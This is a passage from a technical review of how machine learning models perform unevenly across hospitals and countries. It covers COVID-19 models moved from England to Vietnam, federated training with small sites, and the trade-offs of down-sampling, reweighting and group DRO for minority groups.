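Every model flagged at least three quarters of the uninfected Vietnamese patients as positive. The ordinary network's positive results there were correct 78.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% if it had called every patient positive. Vietnam also accounts for most of the spread in false positive rates. If the rate were 24% in all four English groups and 83% in Vietnam, the standard deviation would be about 0.24, close to the network's actual 0.246.

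Reinforcement learning raised the network's AUROC in Vietnam from 0.723 to 0.781, still below the 0.842 to 0.888 it reached in England. In practice, the change was much smaller. The Vietnamese test set had 364 patients, about 92 of them uninfected. The new model correctly ruled out infection in about six more of these 92 but missed about eight more infected patients. Across all five sources, sensitivity rose from 81.1% to 82.9% and specificity fell from 76.1% to 71.6%, so the new model found about 50 more infections but raised about 1,360 more false alarms.

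Dropping breathing rate made the true and false positive rates more even but lowered AUROC in Vietnam, because breathing rate is also the most useful measurement for detecting COVID-19. XGBoost was the least fair model by equalized odds but had the highest AUROC in Vietnam. It ranked Vietnamese patients reasonably well, but the shared threshold was far too low for them. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold for each hospital but did not test this.

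The study can't show how much of the gap comes from Vietnam's small share of the data, because that share never varied. The task was also harder there because uninfected patients in Ho Chi Minh City often had pneumonia or another infection that resembles COVID-19, whereas uninfected patients in an English emergency department might have a broken leg. Even a model trained on equal numbers of patients from each hospital might be less accurate in Ho Chi Minh City.

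### Does the hospital carry real information about risk?

One objection to hiding which hospital a patient came from is that patients at some hospitals are more likely to be infected, and a doctor would be wrong to ignore that. Suppose a blood result is twice as common in infected patients as in uninfected ones. With the prevalences above, a patient with this result has about an 86% chance of having COVID-19 in Ho Chi Minh City and an 8% chance in Birmingham.

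The adversarial method partly addresses this because the adversary also receives the patient's true infection status, so it gains nothing from infection being more common at one hospital. Equalized odds allows the model to flag more people where more are infected. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 25% everywhere, the model would flag 74% of patients in Ho Chi Minh City and 28% in Birmingham. Yang and colleagues note that an adversary without the true infection status would instead force predictions to be independent of the hospital.

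But equalized odds still prevents a model from making full use of local prevalence. Suppose a model correctly gives the two patients in the example probabilities of 86% and 8%. Any threshold between those values will flag the Vietnamese patient and clear the English one. Over many patients, this makes both the true and false positive rates higher in Vietnam than in England, which violates equalized odds even though the probabilities are right.

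The researchers don't fully resolve this conflict. In the adversarial study, they discuss it mainly for ethnicity and recommend adjusting models as more evidence emerges about real differences in risk. In the reinforcement learning study, Yang and colleagues say separate models may be best for a tool serving one hospital, or for a disease whose risk varies greatly between ethnic groups. They defend a shared model partly because running several can be too demanding for hospitals.

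Whether to keep the information also depends on how long it will stay true. Bedfordshire's prevalence is high because its data were collected between January and March 2021, during England's second wave. A model that learned to associate Bedfordshire with COVID-19 would overestimate the risk there once the wave had passed. Local prevalence is more useful if someone can update it separately from the rest of the model.

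### Moving an English model to Vietnam

Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, trained a network on Oxford patients, without any data from Vietnam. They then tested it on 1,820 patients in Ho Chi Minh City and 1,611 at a similar hospital in Hanoi, where 65.4% had COVID-19.

They also tried two ways of using local data. One was to train a new network on the earliest 20% of a Vietnamese hospital's patients, which is 364 people in Ho Chi Minh City and about 322 in Hanoi. The other was fine-tuning, in which the Oxford network continues training on those same patients. Another 20% served to choose a local threshold, and the remaining 60% were for testing. These are the AUROCs when each hospital used its own data:

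| Model | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford network, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| New local network | 0.664 | 0.662 |
| Oxford network, fine-tuned locally | 0.707 | 0.650 |

The Oxford network did little better than guessing in either city, although it scored 0.76 to 0.82 in England. Training on a few hundred local patients worked better than training on the entire Oxford dataset. Starting the local training from the Oxford network raised the score by another 0.043 in Ho Chi Minh City but did not raise it in Hanoi. The unchanged Oxford network was tested on all patients, and its scores were slightly lower on only the later 60%, at 0.562 and 0.489.

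Where the threshold was chosen also mattered. The team had set the Oxford network's threshold for 85% sensitivity, but the network's sensitivity ranged from 69% in Bedfordshire to 91% in Ho Chi Minh City. Its specificity was only 14% in Ho Chi Minh City and 16% in Hanoi. The networks trained in Ho Chi Minh City, with a threshold chosen there, had sensitivities of 85% to 87% and specificities of 31% to 37% across the two hospitals.

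This comparison changes both the model and the threshold. A new threshold alone could not have fixed the Oxford network, because it would change how many patients the network flags but not how it ranks them. Yang and colleagues summarize an earlier comparison within England in which fine-tuning also worked better than adjusting only the threshold.

The Vietnamese records lacked several blood tests that were useful in England. To fill the gaps, the team found the most similar English patients for each Vietnamese patient and combined their values. This raised the unchanged network's AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City from 0.577 to 0.590 and made no significant difference in Hanoi. With fine-tuning, it added one to three points, which was also not significant. The filled-in values come from English patients, so they may introduce English patterns into the Vietnamese data.

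The pooled XGBoost model scored 0.836 in Ho Chi Minh City, much better than any of these results, but it was trained on three times as many patients from that hospital and used blood cell counts missing from the transfer study. It was also tested on a random sample of patients, while the transfer study tested on later patients.

### The smallest sites in federated training

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling records. Federated learning, which the phone study of mood also used, lets them train a shared model by exchanging only its parameters. The most common method, federated averaging, gives more weight to sites with more data, so a large hospital can dominate the shared model just as it would dominate pooled data.

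*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (Jackson, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used records of 22,234 people with HIV from six sites in five countries. Haiti supplied 61% of the patients, and the smallest site, in Honduras, supplied 283. For predicting death within a year, the overall AUROC was 0.747 with separate local models, 0.757 with federated averaging and 0.762 with pooled data. The two Honduran sites and Mexico gained the most from federated training, while Haiti gained almost nothing.

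To see whether size explained this, the team shuffled all the patients and divided them into six groups of the original sizes. The smaller groups again gained more, but the amounts often differed from those at the real sites. One Honduran site had gained much more than the other, despite their similar size. In a second experiment, the team created artificial sites from Brazilian patients and made them increasingly different. Federated models got worse as the differences grew, and local models could be the better choice when the sites were very different.

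The smallest site provides little evidence. Only 13 of its 283 patients died within a year, and each test used a third of the patients, so a typical test included about four deaths. Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 250 random divisions of the patients, which reduces the effect of any one division but doesn't increase the number of deaths in the data.

Three other studies compare small and large sites. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* measures angles of the spine and pelvis in medical images. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) simulates a federation of four hospitals. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) predicts twelve outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator,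 for intensive care patients at three US health systems.

| Task and measure | Site | Local model | Federated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic angle, average error | Two hospitals with many images | 5.9°, 6.5° | 5.1°, 4.9° |
| | Two hospitals with few images | 11.1°, 16.5° | 5.4°, 6.9° |
| Heart disease, score | Largest, 242 patients | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| | Smallest, 98 patients | 74.8% | 83.2% |
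| Intensive care, AUROC | Largest, about 65,800 stays | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| | Smallest, 22,000 stays | 0.770 | 0.771 |

The pelvic measurements show the clearest benefit for hospitals with little data, perhaps because an angle means the same thing everywhere. The heart disease result is weaker evidence, since a gain of 8.4 points amounts to about eight patients even if all 98 were in the test set. In the intensive care study, even the smallest site had a lot of data. Burkhart and colleagues found that local models generally caught up after about 3,000 training examples, and that even full pooling raised their best model's AUROC at the smallest site only from 0.801 to 0.805.

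A larger federation had similar results. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026), 24 of 25 centers improved when they trained together, and the average AUROC rose from 0.845 to 0.872. Centers with the lowest local scores tended to gain the most. Some of that pattern may be chance, because a center that scored low through bad luck would probably improve anyway.

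Training together can also help some sites and hurt others. In *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, additional rounds of training improved the results at some of the three sites and worsened them at others, so the team had to compromise on a single stopping point.

Unequal site sizes can improve federated learning. *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* (2026) compared federations of one large site and several small ones with federations of equal-sized sites, using the same total amount of data. The unequal federations performed better, especially when there was little data overall. The researchers suspect that the large site trains a good model early and the small sites then build on it. If so, splitting the same data more evenly would leave no site with enough to train that early model.

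## What is gained and lost by discarding data from the largest countries?

A developer who can't collect more data in Paraguay can raise its share of the training set by down-sampling the other countries, as the activity study did. Cutting every country to Paraguay's 6,998 reports leaves 34,990 of the 216,254 reports, or 16%.

| Country | Reports before | Reports after | Share kept | Growth in typical error |
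|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 116,170 | 6,998 | 6% | 4.1 times |
| Mongolia | 65,387 | 6,998 | 11% | 3.1 times |
| UK | 20,238 | 6,998 | 35% | 1.7 times |
| Denmark | 7,461 | 6,998 | 94% | 1.03 times |
| Paraguay | 6,998 | 6,998 | 100% | None |

The last column applies to estimates that use only one country's reports, such as how often Italian students study in the evening. The typical error grows with the square root of the factor by which the number of reports is reduced, so keeping 6% of the reports makes the error about four times as large.

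That calculation assumes independent reports, but reports from the same student resemble each other. Suppose a tenth of the variation between reports comes from lasting differences between students. The squared error of an Italian average is then proportional to

0.1 / (number of students) + 0.9 / (number of reports)

Discarding reports at random removes most of them but keeps nearly all 259 students, so the typical error grows by only 14%. Most of the discarded reports would have added little, because other reports from the same students remain.

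Down-sampling can also remove uncommon behavior from the data, as Assi and colleagues warned. Suppose 12 Italian reports come from students who study while walking. Each has a 6% chance of staying in the training set, so there is a 48% chance that the model is trained without any Italian example of this behavior.

A milder cut, which limits each country to the UK's 20,238 reports, keeps 75,173 reports and raises Paraguay's share from 3% to 9%. The phone studies tried only the full cut.

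### What the scaling law predicts

In Rolf and colleagues' scaling law, one part of a country's error depends on how many examples that country has, and another part depends on the total across all countries. Down-sampling keeps all the examples from Paraguay, the smallest country, but divides the total by 6.18. The second part of Paraguay's error then grows by a factor of 6.18^q, where q is the exponent on the total, or about 2.5 if q = 0.5. Under this law, down-sampling can never help the smallest country, because the second part grows for any q above zero.

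The harm may still be very small. Applying some of the team's fitted values to a fall from 216,254 to 34,990 examples gives these increases in error:

| Data and group | Model | q | Growth of the shared part | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online courses, less educated | Random forest | 0.63 | 3.2 times | 0.0005 of AUROC |
| Census, men | Random forest | 0.50 | 2.5 times | 0.07 percentage points |
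| Skin photos, under 55 | Neural network | 0.30 | 1.7 times | 0.007 of AUROC |
| Book reviews, fantasy | Logistic regression | 0.39 | 2.0 times | 0.08 stars |

The random forests lose almost nothing, because with so many examples the shared part of their error is already very small. These figures are extrapolations to larger training sets than the team used. The loss on phone data could be greater, because the reports aren't independent.

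If down-sampling does help Paraguay, the cause must be something the law omits, most likely that data from the larger countries biases the model towards patterns that don't hold in Paraguay.

### Pull against noise

A simple case shows how the two effects compete. Suppose a model has to estimate one number for Paraguay, such as the average step count around a report, and the true Italian average differs from it by *d* standard deviations. With independent reports, the expected squared error is:

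| Data used | Error from the pull | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| All Italian and Paraguayan reports | (0.943 d)² | 1 / 123,168 |
| 6,998 reports from each country | (0.5 d)² | 1 / 13,996 |
| Paraguayan reports only | 0 | 1 / 6,998 |

Keeping everything is best if *d* is below 0.010, and using only Paraguayan reports is best if it is above 0.017. The equal mixture is best only between these values, or between about 0.025 and 0.08 if students differ as in the earlier example. A real model estimates many quantities at once, and some differ between countries much more than others, so no single way of cutting the data is best for all of them.

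In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) found the same trade-off in a mathematical analysis of large models that predict a number. Their two groups have the same inputs but different relationships between inputs and outcome. With 80% of the data from the large group, down-sampling helped the small group most when the relationships differed strongly. When the relationships were nearly the same and the model had many more parameters than examples, down-sampling did slightly worse than keeping all the data.

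Down-sampling can't resolve a direct contradiction between countries. In the earlier example with user names, cutting country A from 900 profiles to 100 leaves equal numbers of fake and real profiles among the unusual names, and also among the common ones. A model that uses only this feature can then do no better than guess. The error rate in country B falls from 80% to 50%, while A's rises from 20% to 50%.

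Down-sampling helps more when another feature works in both countries but the model neglects it. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simplified setting that a model trained in the ordinary way tends to learn the majority's traits and needs additional training to learn features specific to the minority.

### How extreme examples move a boundary

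*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains one form of this pull with the maximum-margin classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary that leaves the widest possible gap on each side. Only the examples closest to the boundary affect its position.

Suppose a hypothetical dataset has one feature and two classes with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions of equal spread. One class has 116,170 examples, the number of Italian reports, and the other has 6,998, the number of Paraguayan reports.

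1. The most extreme example in the large class typically lies about 4.3 standard deviations from the class average. In the small class the distance is about 3.6, because fewer draws produce fewer extremes.
2. The boundary lies halfway between the two classes' most extreme examples, so it ends up about a third of a standard deviation too close to the small class.
3. Cutting the large class to 6,998 examples reduces its typical reach to 3.6 as well, and the boundary returns to the middle, apart from chance variation.

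A uniform distribution spreads examples evenly over a fixed range, so even 6,998 examples come very close to the ends of that range, and 116,170 can't go beyond them. The boundary is already in the middle, so discarding data gains nothing.

The effect in this example is small in absolute terms. If each class average lies 4.3 standard deviations from the midpoint, the shift raises the small class's error rate from about 9 to 37 per million.

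Unequal groups within the classes can have a larger effect, because they tilt the boundary instead of shifting it. Suppose one feature indicates whether a student is alone and another indicates the country, and most of the data are from Italian students who are alone and Mongolian students who are not. With Gaussian data, the large groups can extend so far that the classifier learns the same boundary as it would without the small groups. It then relies on the country to predict whether a student is alone, much more than it would with equal groups. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove this only for cases where the large groups' extra reach exceeds the distance between the large and small groups of the same class.

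They also tested down-sampling on two standard image datasets. In Waterbirds, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. In CelebA, it has to recognize blond hair in photos of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos show blond men. A group here combines a label with another attribute, such as blond and male.

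| Dataset | Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | All data | 89% | 63% |
| | Equal groups | 93% | 88% |
| CelebA | All data | 95% | 36% |
| | Equal groups | 91% | 83% |

These gains required discarding less data than it seems. The researchers first trained the whole network on all the photos, then retrained only its last layer on groups of equal size, so the earlier layers still benefited from the full dataset.

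*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the margin explanation. In its experiments, the last layer approached the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly, and the margin was a poor predictor of accuracy on each group. The balance of the data mattered much more. Retraining the last layer on better-balanced data greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but retraining it on data with the original imbalance did not help. The results confirm that balancing can help neural networks but suggest that extreme examples are not the main reason.

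### Shortcuts in large networks

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) offer a different explanation, based on memorization, in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. An overparameterized network has more than enough parameters to fit every training example perfectly. It can do this by learning a general pattern and memorizing the exceptions, and training tends to favor the solution with the fewest examples to memorize.

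Suppose 2,700 training photos follow a shortcut, such as blond hair on women, and 300 do not. Suppose also that the features that truly show hair color are unclear in 20% of all photos. The network then has these choices:

| Training set | Exceptions if it uses the shortcut | Exceptions if it uses the true features |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 photos | 300 | 600 |
| 300 that follow the shortcut, 300 that don't | 300 | 120 |

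A model trained on all the photos has less to memorize if it relies on the shortcut, but after down-sampling it has less to memorize if it relies on the true features. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models, in which the amount of memorization grows with the number of examples in the small groups when the model uses the shortcut, and with the total number of examples when it uses the true features.

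This also explains why reweighting can fail in such a network. Once the network has memorized the 300 exceptions, their training error is close to zero, so giving them more weight doesn't help.

The results on CelebA fit this account:

| Model and training | Share of data used | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, reweighting | 100% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large networks, reweighting | 100% | Lower than in the small network | Over 60% |
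| Large network, down-sampling | 3.4% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

A large network trained after discarding nearly 97% of the photos had a worst-group error ten percentage points lower than the small network's, with almost the same average error. But the two models differ in size as well as in training method. Comparing only large networks isolates the effect of the method better, and there the difference in worst-group error is more than 45 points.

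In *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), an analysis of last-layer retraining with unequal classes, down-sampling the larger class to the size of the smaller one gave much higher error for both classes than weighting did. The gap grew with the number of parameters per example, which down-sampling increases. If the smaller class makes up 5% of the data, down-sampling leaves a tenth of the examples, so there are ten times as many parameters per example. Down-sampling may have done worse here than on CelebA because the main problem is unequal class sizes, and there is no shortcut for it to remove.

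### How much careful training changes the result

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared down-sampling with other methods on four datasets. CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Group DRO is a training method that gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest error. The last four columns give worst-group accuracy:

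| Dataset | Share kept by down-sampling | Ordinary training | Down-sampling | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 3% | 79.7% | 85.6% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% |
| CivilComments | 19% | 61.3% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI | 4% | 67.6% | 68.9% | 69.6% | 78.0% |

Down-sampling raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by six points in the study by Idrissi and colleagues, compared with 47 in the study by Chaudhuri and colleagues. The gains differ mainly because ordinary training reached 79.7% in the first study and 36% in the second. Ordinary training probably did better in the first study because Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, then chose the settings and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. Much of the apparent benefit of discarding data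 can therefore come from comparing it with a poorly tuned model.

Recording the group of each validation example mattered more than the choice between most of these methods. When the team selected models by average rather than worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 points for down-sampling and 16 for ordinary training. For a model that serves several countries, the equivalent is a validation set that records each person's country and includes enough people from each one.

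Down-sampling was less sensitive than reweighting to other training choices. Without early stopping and strong regularization (a penalty that keeps the parameters small), down-sampling lost 1.5 points on average, while reweighting lost 12. Each pass through the training data also took only about 5 minutes with down-sampling, compared with 39 for ordinary training.

On MultiNLI, down-sampling was nine points behind group DRO. The shortcut in that dataset is that words such as "no" and "never" often signal a contradiction, but these words appear in only a small part of the data. A model still needs other clues for most sentences, and down-sampling discarded 96% of the examples from which it could have learned those clues. Activity recognition may be more like MultiNLI than Waterbirds, since a student's country is only a weak clue to whether the student is eating or studying.

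### Equal countries can still have unequal labels

The phone studies gave each country the same number of reports, while the image and text studies equalized the number of examples for every combination of label and attribute. A model can still use the country as a shortcut when only the number of reports per country is balanced.

In the data on whether students were alone, Paraguay has about 9,700 reports, so cutting every country to that number would leave 48,500. Mongolia would still supply about 32% of the "not alone" reports and 9% of the "alone" ones, so recognizing Mongolian phones would still help the model predict the answer.

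Breaking the link between country and answer requires equal numbers of both answers in every country. The smallest of the ten country-answer combinations is Paraguay's 4,400 "not alone" reports, so cutting every combination to that size leaves 44,000 reports. This discards only slightly more data than balancing the countries alone. Balancing twelve activities across five countries would mean cutting 60 combinations to the size of the rarest one.

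The choice of groups can decide whether balancing helps. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), some choices raised overall performance by more than 0.07 and others lowered it by up to 0.08. Balancing over random groups generally did worse than ordinary training. Groups that matched the source of the bias worked best, but a large performance gap between groups was not enough to identify them. If the real difference between Aalborg and Trento is the students' ages or phones, balancing by country may discard data without removing the cause of the bias.

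The experiments by Alloula and colleagues can't settle whether balance is worth the lost data, because they kept the total number of examples fixed.

### How much the discarded data could have helped

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, calculated how much any method could gain from the data that down-sampling throws away. They assume that the same input has the same chance of each label in both groups, and that this chance changes gradually as the input changes. The groups differ only in which inputs are common. If *v* is the overlap between their inputs, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, the worst-case excess error of any method is at least

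1 / (200 × [n_small × (2 − v) + n_large × v]^(1/3))

Excess error is how far a method's error exceeds the lowest possible error on a test with equal numbers from each group. The worst case covers every pair of groups that fits the assumptions, so a method can do better on particular data.

With Italy's and Paraguay's numbers of reports, the bound changes with overlap as follows:

| Overlap | Value in square brackets | Bound, relative to no overlap |
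|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,996 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 24,913 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 68,582 | 59% |
| 1 | 123,168 | 48% |

If inputs from the two countries don't overlap, the Italian reports cover only cases that never occur in Paraguay, and even an unlimited number of them would not remove the error there. Italian reports are as useful as local ones when the overlap is complete, and could then roughly halve the bound. A simple method trained on equal amounts of data from each country has an excess error of at most a constant divided by n_small^(1/3), whatever the overlap. This bound is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee when overlap is low, but not when it is high.

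This result means that discarding data can do little harm, not that it helps. A method that used all the data well could match down-sampling in every case.

Chatterji and colleagues tested the prediction on unequal classes, starting with 2,500 photos of cats and 500 of dogs. Adding only dog photos raised accuracy by about six points. Adding only cat photos raised accuracy little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original ratio was less than two points better than adding only dog photos. If countries behave the same way, recruiting more students in Asunción would improve results for Paraguay much more than keeping or discarding Italian reports would.

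### Do these results apply to random forests?

Most of the theory above concerns straight boundaries or neural networks, but the phone studies' main results come from random forests, so the argument about Gaussian and uniform data doesn't carry over directly. Each tree in a random forest repeatedly splits the training reports by whether a sensor value is above some threshold, then predicts from the labels in each final group. An extreme Italian report can change the groups around it, but there is no single boundary for it to move.

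The memorization argument applies only partly to random forests. A fully grown tree can fit its training data perfectly, as a large network can, but it isn't trained to minimize the number of exceptions. It chooses one split at a time, usually the one that best separates the labels among the reports that reach that point. Italy and Mongolia supply most of the reports near the top of the tree, so they largely determine the first splits. A tree can also take a shortcut by splitting on missing sensor data that identifies a phone as Mongolian. Large countries can therefore influence a forest too, but the experiments with networks can't show how strongly.

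The limit proved by Chatterji and colleagues applies to every method, including forests. Their simple method resembles a decision tree, since it divides the inputs into intervals and predicts the most common label in each. The assumption of one shared rule is harder to justify for the phone data, where the same sensor readings may indicate different activities in different countries.

Rolf and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on random forests. They found that giving more weight to examples from under-represented groups had little effect on the forests' errors in the course and census data. One possible explanation is that a model fitted mostly to the larger group also suited the smaller one fairly well. If so, down-sampling the larger group would mainly have lost data.

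Another explanation is that the weights couldn't change the predictions much. If every report in a final compartment has the same label, the prediction there is the same whatever the weights, although weights can still affect which splits the tree chooses. Down-sampling removes reports altogether, so it could change the compartments more. The distinction matters for Paraguay, because down-sampling could help there only if this explanation is right.

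## What can be done instead of discarding data?

A developer can raise Paraguay's influence on a model without discarding any Italian reports by giving each Paraguayan report more weight in training. Each report gets the weight γ/α, where γ is its country's share of the model's intended users and α is that country's share of the training data. For an app that should serve the five countries equally, γ is 0.2 for each country. A Paraguayan report then has a weight of 0.2/0.032 ≈ 6.2 and an Italian one 0.2/0.537 ≈ 0.37, so one Paraguayan report counts as much as about 17 Italian ones.

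Reweighting adds almost no computation to training, but it gives a few thousand reports a large influence on the result, so chance differences among them matter more.

### Effective sample size

*Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) gives the usual formula for how many examples a weighted analysis really uses:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size ranges from 1, when one example has all the weight, to *n*, when all *n* weights are equal. Weighting the five countries equally gives about 71,400 effective reports, compared with 34,990 after down-sampling. An average over the weighted data would be about as precise as an unweighted average over 71,400 reports.

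With equal country weights, the effective sample size is 25 / Σ(1/n_c), where n_c is the number of reports from country c. Denmark and Paraguay account for 79% of the sum, so even an unlimited number of Italian reports would raise the effective sample size only to about 73,200. Weighting also adds no information about Paraguay, which still has 6,998 reports.

The formula assumes that all reports vary equally and independently. If Danish and Paraguayan reports had twice the variance of the others, the figure would fall from 71,400 to about 39,900. *balance* (2023), which describes software for weighting surveys, adds the assumption that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. That is doubtful here, because the weights and the students' activities both depend on the country.

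Suppose again that a tenth of the variation comes from lasting differences between students. The typical error of an average that counts all five countries equally is then only about 2% larger after down-sampling than with weighting, because the error depends mostly on the number of independent students and both methods keep nearly all of them. Weighting still has the advantage of keeping every example of uncommon behavior.

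### Why weights can lose their effect

Loss weights can stop having an effect once a large network has memorized its training data, as in the CelebA example, because 17 times a loss of almost zero is still almost zero.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested weighting by training networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect. When the researchers removed some photos of one class, the network favored the other, and weighting did not correct this.

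Weights can still matter in practice, because many developers stop training much earlier. Byrd and Lipton note that people usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes through the data, but with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. Penalizing large parameters also preserved some of the weights' effect, but that effect then depends partly on the size of the penalty, so it is hard to know how much correction a given weight produces.

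Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why re-weighting helps early in training. They trained a network on two common digits with 100 images each and two rare ones with 10 each. Without re-weighting, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the rare digits from each other only by step 183. With re-weighting, it had learned all these distinctions more evenly by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, ordinary training learns to separate common classes about √R times as fast as rare ones, where R is the ratio of their sizes. Suitable loss weights make the speeds equal, but both kinds of training end at the same solution. These results concern classes, and they may not hold for a small country whose data resemble a large country's.

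Rolf and colleagues found that weighting helped most when a group had a very small share of the training data. It helped less than starting with a good mixture of data, and it increased the error on the book reviews.

### Repeating examples and stopping short of equality

Instead of changing the weights, a developer can draw reports from small countries more often. Drawing each Paraguayan report 17 times as often as an Italian one has the same average effect on a training step as weighting it 17 times as heavily. But the copies add no new information, and a network can memorize them. Hill and colleagues found that either repeating or upweighting examples from small groups can substantially lower worst-group accuracy during training on CelebA and CivilComments.

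A compromise is to correct only part of the imbalance. Zhao and Thrampoulidis report that several earlier studies found weights based on the square root of class size to be robust. Applied to countries, such weights would make a Paraguayan report count about four times as much as an Italian one.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) first cuts the larger classes to a chosen multiple of the smallest, then repeats examples from the smaller classes until all are equal in size. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, this did better than cutting alone, repeating alone or weighting. On CelebA, cutting alone was best, but the combination avoided much of the damage that repeating alone caused.

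For the phone data, a limit of three times Paraguay's reports would keep 76,685 different reports. The formula gives these results:

| Method | Weight of a Paraguayan report relative to an Italian one | Paraguay's share of the total weight | Effective reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 3% | 216,254 |
| Square-root weights | 4.1 | 9% | 165,200 |
| Equal country weights | 16.6 | 20% | 71,400 |
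| Cut to three times the smallest, then repeat | 3 | 20% | 59,300 |
| Down-sampling | 1 | 20% | 34,990 |

The mixture discards 65% of the reports, but its effective sample size is only 17% lower than with weighting. It also repeats each Paraguayan report only three times, which reduces the risk of harm from memorization.

### Minimizing the worst country's loss

All the methods so far fix the weights in advance, based on how much data each country has. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, sets them according to how badly the model is doing. It looks for the parameters that make the highest country loss as small as possible:

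minimize over θ: max over *g* of L_g(θ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters and L_g its average loss in country *g*. In practice, training alternates between two steps. One multiplies each country's weight q_g by exp(η L_g), where η is a small number, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The other adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss.

Group DRO had a clear lead on MultiNLI. On images, Rolf and colleagues found that it reduced group losses more than weighting did, and sometimes lowered the average loss too. They did not use it with random forests, such as those in the phone studies, because the standard algorithm relies on gradients and isn't easy to adapt to them.

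Group DRO uses higher loss as a sign of worse service, but some countries may just be harder to predict. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) shows this problem in speech recognition, where longer recordings tend to have higher losses. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight, although it was among the languages the model recognized best.

Suppose Paraguay's loss stays at 1.4 and Italy's at 1.0 because Paraguayan activities are harder to predict. With η = 0.1 and equal starting weights, Paraguay has 7.4 times Italy's weight after 50 updates. The ratio keeps growing until Italy's data has almost no effect on training.

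Bartelds and colleagues slow this down by dividing each country's loss by q_g + α before the update, so a country that already has a large weight gains less. In the example, with α = 0.1, the weights settle at 60% and 40%. They also compared languages on batches with roughly equal amounts of audio. In each of five sets of languages, the method reduced the error for the worst-served language, by up to 47.1%. The average error fell by up to 32.9%.

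*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) adds a penalty to group DRO for moving the group weights away from equal. A stronger penalty keeps the weights closer together, and a very weak one gives ordinary group DRO.

Group DRO can also work poorly for countries with few students in the data. If a network memorizes the reports of 42 Paraguayan students, its training loss on them may be very low even though it fails on new students from Paraguay. Group DRO would then move weight away from Paraguay. Measuring the loss on students outside the training set would avoid this, but would leave even fewer Paraguayan students for training.

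### Sampling faces by continent and country

The most direct test of these ideas across countries comes from identity checks. *Reducing Geographic Performance Differentials for Face Recognition* (Bruveris, Gietema and colleagues, 2020) used 6.8 million pairs of images collected by the company Onfido, each pairing a selfie with a photo of the same person's identity document. Europe supplied 61% of the pairs, the Americas 15%, Asia 4.7%, Africa 0.5% and Oceania 0.3%. The country was unknown for the rest.

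The system can accept a selfie and a document from different people (a false match) or reject the document's real owner (a false rejection). The researchers set the threshold so that, overall, one in 100,000 pairs of different people matched.

The initial network, trained mostly on photos of celebrities, falsely rejected more than 20% of people. Training it further on the Onfido data reduced this to 0.6% but made false-match rates more unequal across regions. When the selfie and document both came from Africa, the false-match rate was about 100 times the overall rate, compared with about 1.5 times for Europe and the Americas.

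The team then changed how often training drew images from each place:

| Sampling | How often training drew each group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continent, equal | Equally often | Much smaller gap |
| Continent, adjusted | Africa and Asia three times as often as the others | Slightly better than equal |
| Continent, dynamic | More often where false matches were common | Similar to adjusted |
| Country, adjusted | Countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America four times as often as the others | Fewer false matches than continent sampling in most countries |
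| Country, dynamic | More often where false matches were common | Worse than country, adjusted |

Sampling by continent cut the ratio of the African to the European false-match rate from 63 to 2.5. Bruveris and colleagues suspect that adjusted weights worked better than equal ones because images from Europe, the Americas and Oceania look more alike, so treating them as three separate groups gives that kind of image too much influence.

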